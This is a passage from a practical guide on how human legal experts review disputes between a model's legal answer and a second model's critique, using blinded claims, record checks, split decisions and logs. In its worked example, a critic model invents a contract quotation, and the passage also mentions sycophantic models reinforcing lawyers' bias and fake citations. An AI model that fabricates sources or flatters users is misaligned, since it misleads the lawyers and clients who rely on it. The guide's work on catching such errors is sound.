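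Recording a first view does not fully protect an expert. Midwest Frontier AI describes a University of Minnesota trial with about 100 law students, in which one group used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only as a final editor. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that students who began with stronger analyses sometimes made them worse by accepting the model's revisions. The expert should therefore depart from the note only for a reason found in the documents or the law, and write that reason down.

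The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students in the same trial who used the model early did better later, even without it, so the trial gives no reason to keep models away from the early work. A model can help the expert find the relevant clauses, as long as it doesn't also supply a verdict. The expert also shouldn't show the note to a model and ask for its opinion, because models' sycophancy can reinforce a lawyer's confirmation bias, as Ott warns in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*.

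### Step 3: Hide the names and split the text into single claims

An assistant removes the models' names and turns the answer and critique into a list of single claims, with both positions on each. One entry in the example reads: "Theft by hackers is a disclosure / is not a disclosure." The assistant varies which side's position comes first, so that neither side frames every point. People agree more often on whether an answer is correct when they rate single points, as lawyers did in the contract study by Enguehard and colleagues.

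Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the verdict, but style can still reveal the source. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues found in *Objection Overruled!* (2024) that people without legal training could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's more often than by chance. Rewriting each claim as one plain sentence removes some stylistic clues, but it can also change the meaning, so the expert should compare the sentence with the original text before finalizing a verdict.

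A lawyer working alone can't do this blind, but can still write the note before opening either model's text.

### Step 4: Check the records first

Next, the expert or an assistant settles every claim that a document can prove or disprove. These checks take little effort, and each one leaves less to argue about. They should cover quotations in both the answer and the critique.

For American cases, the free database CourtListener has a tool, Citation Lookup, that opens the decision a citation refers to, one citation at a time. A related service for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in the database and flags those it cannot find. Users can also connect an AI assistant to CourtListener so that the assistant looks up real decisions instead of guessing. Hicks, whose organisation runs the database, notes that Citation Lookup doesn't check whether a case supports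 the point. The organisation's free citator, a tool for checking whether a decision is still good law, is unfinished, so that check usually requires a paid service.

In the example, the expert looks up *Smith v. Jones* in the database, finds that it dates from 2018, and reads the decision, which supports the rule. The amendment is in the file and says what the critic claims. A word search for "shall not apply to personal data" finds nothing in the contract or the amendment, so the critic invented the quotation.

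When a model's statement conflicts with an authentic document, the expert should rely on the document. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) reports that a Turkish enforcement office did the opposite, preferring a model's rent calculation to documents that nobody disputed.

After finding a quotation, the expert still has to decide what it means in context and whether it justifies the conclusion. Nagl separates these two questions from whether the passage exists, which is the only one a program can answer. For example, a student or a court may state a rule only to reject it.

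In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested how well people decide when a model's advice comes with quotations they can check. A default judgment is an order against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Sixty-six law students reviewed debt cases from Los Angeles and decided whether each case met seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. Some also saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant's software discarded any quotation it could not find in the court file and linked each of the others to its page.

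Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than students without it. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Averaged across the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students who used it. The gain of about one point from human review was too small to be statistically reliable. The students saw each recommendation before deciding, so the experiment can't show whether writing down their own view first would have helped them catch more mistakes.

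The statistically clear gains in accuracy came on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for a fact. This fits a finding summarised in *Trusting the Tool* that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone, but can increase over-reliance in other cases.

### Step 5: Decide each objection separately

The expert gives each objection one of four marks. A *decisive* objection is right and changes the conclusion or what the client should do. A *minor* objection is right but changes neither. An *unsound* objection is wrong. An objection is *contested* if both positions on it are defensible.

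| Objection | What the expert finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The amendment raised the cap to $1 million | The signed amendment is in the file and covers failures of data security | Decisive |
| *Smith v. Jones* dates from 2018 | The date in the answer is wrong, but the case supports the rule | Minor |
| Clause 14 exempts "personal data" | The quoted words appear in neither document | Unsound |
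| The theft was a disclosure, so no cap applies | The contract does not define "disclosure", and no binding decision settles the point | Contested |

Counting the objections would be misleading because two are right, but only the one about the amendment makes the advice wrong. Worledge and colleagues sorted errors similarly in an audit of 188 default judgments granted by the Los Angeles court. They found defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% of cases, inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%, and errors that called for an amended document in 32%. A single total would have hidden the few cases in which the court should not have granted judgment.

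On the contested objection, the expert thinks that "disclosure" suggests something the software company did, not something hackers did to it, and that the $1 million cap for data security would have little purpose if every theft of data were exempt from any cap. The opposing argument is that clause 11 requires the company to keep the records secret, and it failed to do so. On that reading, the cap still has a purpose because it covers attacks that expose no records, such as one that shuts down the booking system. The expert finds this argument weaker but respectable.

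### Step 6: Send split decisions to a second and third expert

A second expert then decides the contested objection from the same documents, without seeing the first expert's verdict. If the two disagree, a third expert decides it in the same way.

The NextGen bar exam, a new American licensing exam for lawyers, handles written answers similarly. Two trained graders score each answer without seeing each other's scores. Software compares the scores, and if they differ by more than a set amount, the graders discuss the answer or a senior grader decides. *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), a report by the exam's developer, NCBE, describes a January 2024 trial in which 61 graders scored about 37,000 answers, 44% of them twice. Although the graders shared a rubric, about 30% of the answers scored twice, or roughly 4,900, needed this further review.

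In the physics review, two reviewers agreed at a similar rate, giving the same label to 140 of 196 questions (71%), and a third settled the other 56. Ansari and colleagues had shown the reviewers a preliminary review written by an AI, which may explain some of their agreement. The specialists who reviewed CritPt instead outlined their own approach before reading any reference solution.

A third opinion always produces a majority when there are only two options, which can make an open question look settled. An exam board has to give one grade, but a legal adviser can report that both positions are defensible. In the example, the second expert thinks the theft was a disclosure and the third thinks it was not. All three accept that a competent lawyer could take either view. Their verdict is that both positions are defensible and that two of the three experts favour the cap.

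The client now has better advice than either model gave. It can claim up to $1 million if it proves its case, and it has an arguable claim to the full $1.6 million. If its lawyers think the argument against the cap has a 40% chance of succeeding, the claim is worth about $1.24 million (1.0 + 0.4 × 0.6), before legal costs and other risks. A settlement offer of $1.1 million would seem generous to a client who thought the cap was certain to apply, but low to one who knew about the split.

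A second expert should decide the contested objections and a random sample of the others, perhaps one in ten. Otherwise, the first expert's confident mistakes would go uncorrected.

### Step 7: Keep a log

The log records the documents, the model versions, the expert's first note, each verdict as it stood before any discussion, and the final verdict with its reason. NCBE's system likewise keeps the original and final scores. Nagl also suggests recording why a human changed a model's proposal, since correcting a misapplied criterion is different from changing the criterion.

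After enough disputes, a firm can use the log to estimate a critic's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose the log covers 2,000 claims, and the critic objected to 200 of them. The experts marked 90 objections decisive or minor, 80 unsound and 30 contested. The critic was right in 53% of the uncontested objections (90 / 170).

That figure does not show how many faults the critic missed. To find out, an expert has to check some of the 1,800 claims that drew no objection. If 6 of 150 randomly chosen claims are wrong, the critic missed about 72 faults in total (4% of 1,800):

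detection rate = 90 / (90 + 72) ≈ 56%

false-alarm rate = 80 / (80 + 1,728) ≈ 4%

The sample contains only six faults, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. A larger sample would narrow the range.

The experts need checking too. *Building a Better Process* (Light and Shoemaker, 2025) describes how answers with known scores are hidden among the real ones in NextGen exam grading, to alert graders whose scoring has drifted. A firm could mix a few disputes with known outcomes into its experts' work for the same purpose.

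Showing reviewers the errors in the log may also keep them alert. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. But the survey can't show that the experience made them more careful, because students who check more will also find more invented citations.

### What the law requires of the human

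In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports the legal arguments or there is a serious case for changing it. The duty belongs to the person who signs, so a second model's approval does not satisfy it. Judge Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts have quoted the line, according to Hicks. More than 800 of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve licensed lawyers. In *Noland*, the California Court of Appeal required lawyers to read every authority they cite.

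European law raises the separate issue of whether a human made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or based on explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score is itself an automated decision when someone else relies heavily on it to make a decision.

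Nagl concludes that an examiner who accepts a model's grade without checking it risks making a solely automated decision. The same reasoning could apply to a public office that rejects a tenant's claim because a judge model rejected it. A human has to review the substance, although the law has not settled how much review is enough. A log of the expert's own reasons would help show that this review took place. The rule on solely automated decisions protects individuals, so it would not normally cover advice to a company like the hotel group.

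From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require institutions that use AI to evaluate students to keep logs and put someone in charge who has the competence and authority to overrule the system.

### Cost, and when a shorter check is enough

Suppose the expert spends two hours on the hotel group's dispute and each colleague spends half an hour. At $400 an hour, the review costs $1,200. It is worth the money if the chance of correcting a serious mistake, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, is more than $1,200. The review breaks even at a 2.4% chance if the mistake would cost $50,000, and at a 60% chance if it would cost $2,000.

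Spending too little time is also a problem. Worledge and colleagues estimate that lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each default judgment, checking more than a dozen requirements. The study's trained assistants needed 14 minutes with written guidelines. Clear criteria can offset some of the extra time a second reader takes. NCBE's trial suggested that, once graders knew the new rubrics, grading every answer twice would take about as many hours as grading once had taken under the old system.

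Many disputes need only part of the procedure. If every objection is about a fact of record, fixing the documents and checking the records will settle it without a second expert. The same short check is enough for an internal draft whose mistakes would be easy to correct. Advice that a client will act on also needs the expert's own note and a verdict on each objection. Second and third experts are worth paying for when a contested point decides a large sum. A study of law firms described in IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* similarly recommends setting the amount of human input by the type of task. For court filings, a lawyer has to read every authority, whatever the sum at stake.

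Letting a model decide which items need human review may save less work than expected. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of the items for the results to be as accurate as human grading.

Some decisions should be made before the procedure is finished. For example, the hotel group can send its notice under clause 17 on the first day. Sending it costs almost nothing and does not commit the company to any view of the cap, but the company could lose its whole claim if it misses the deadline.
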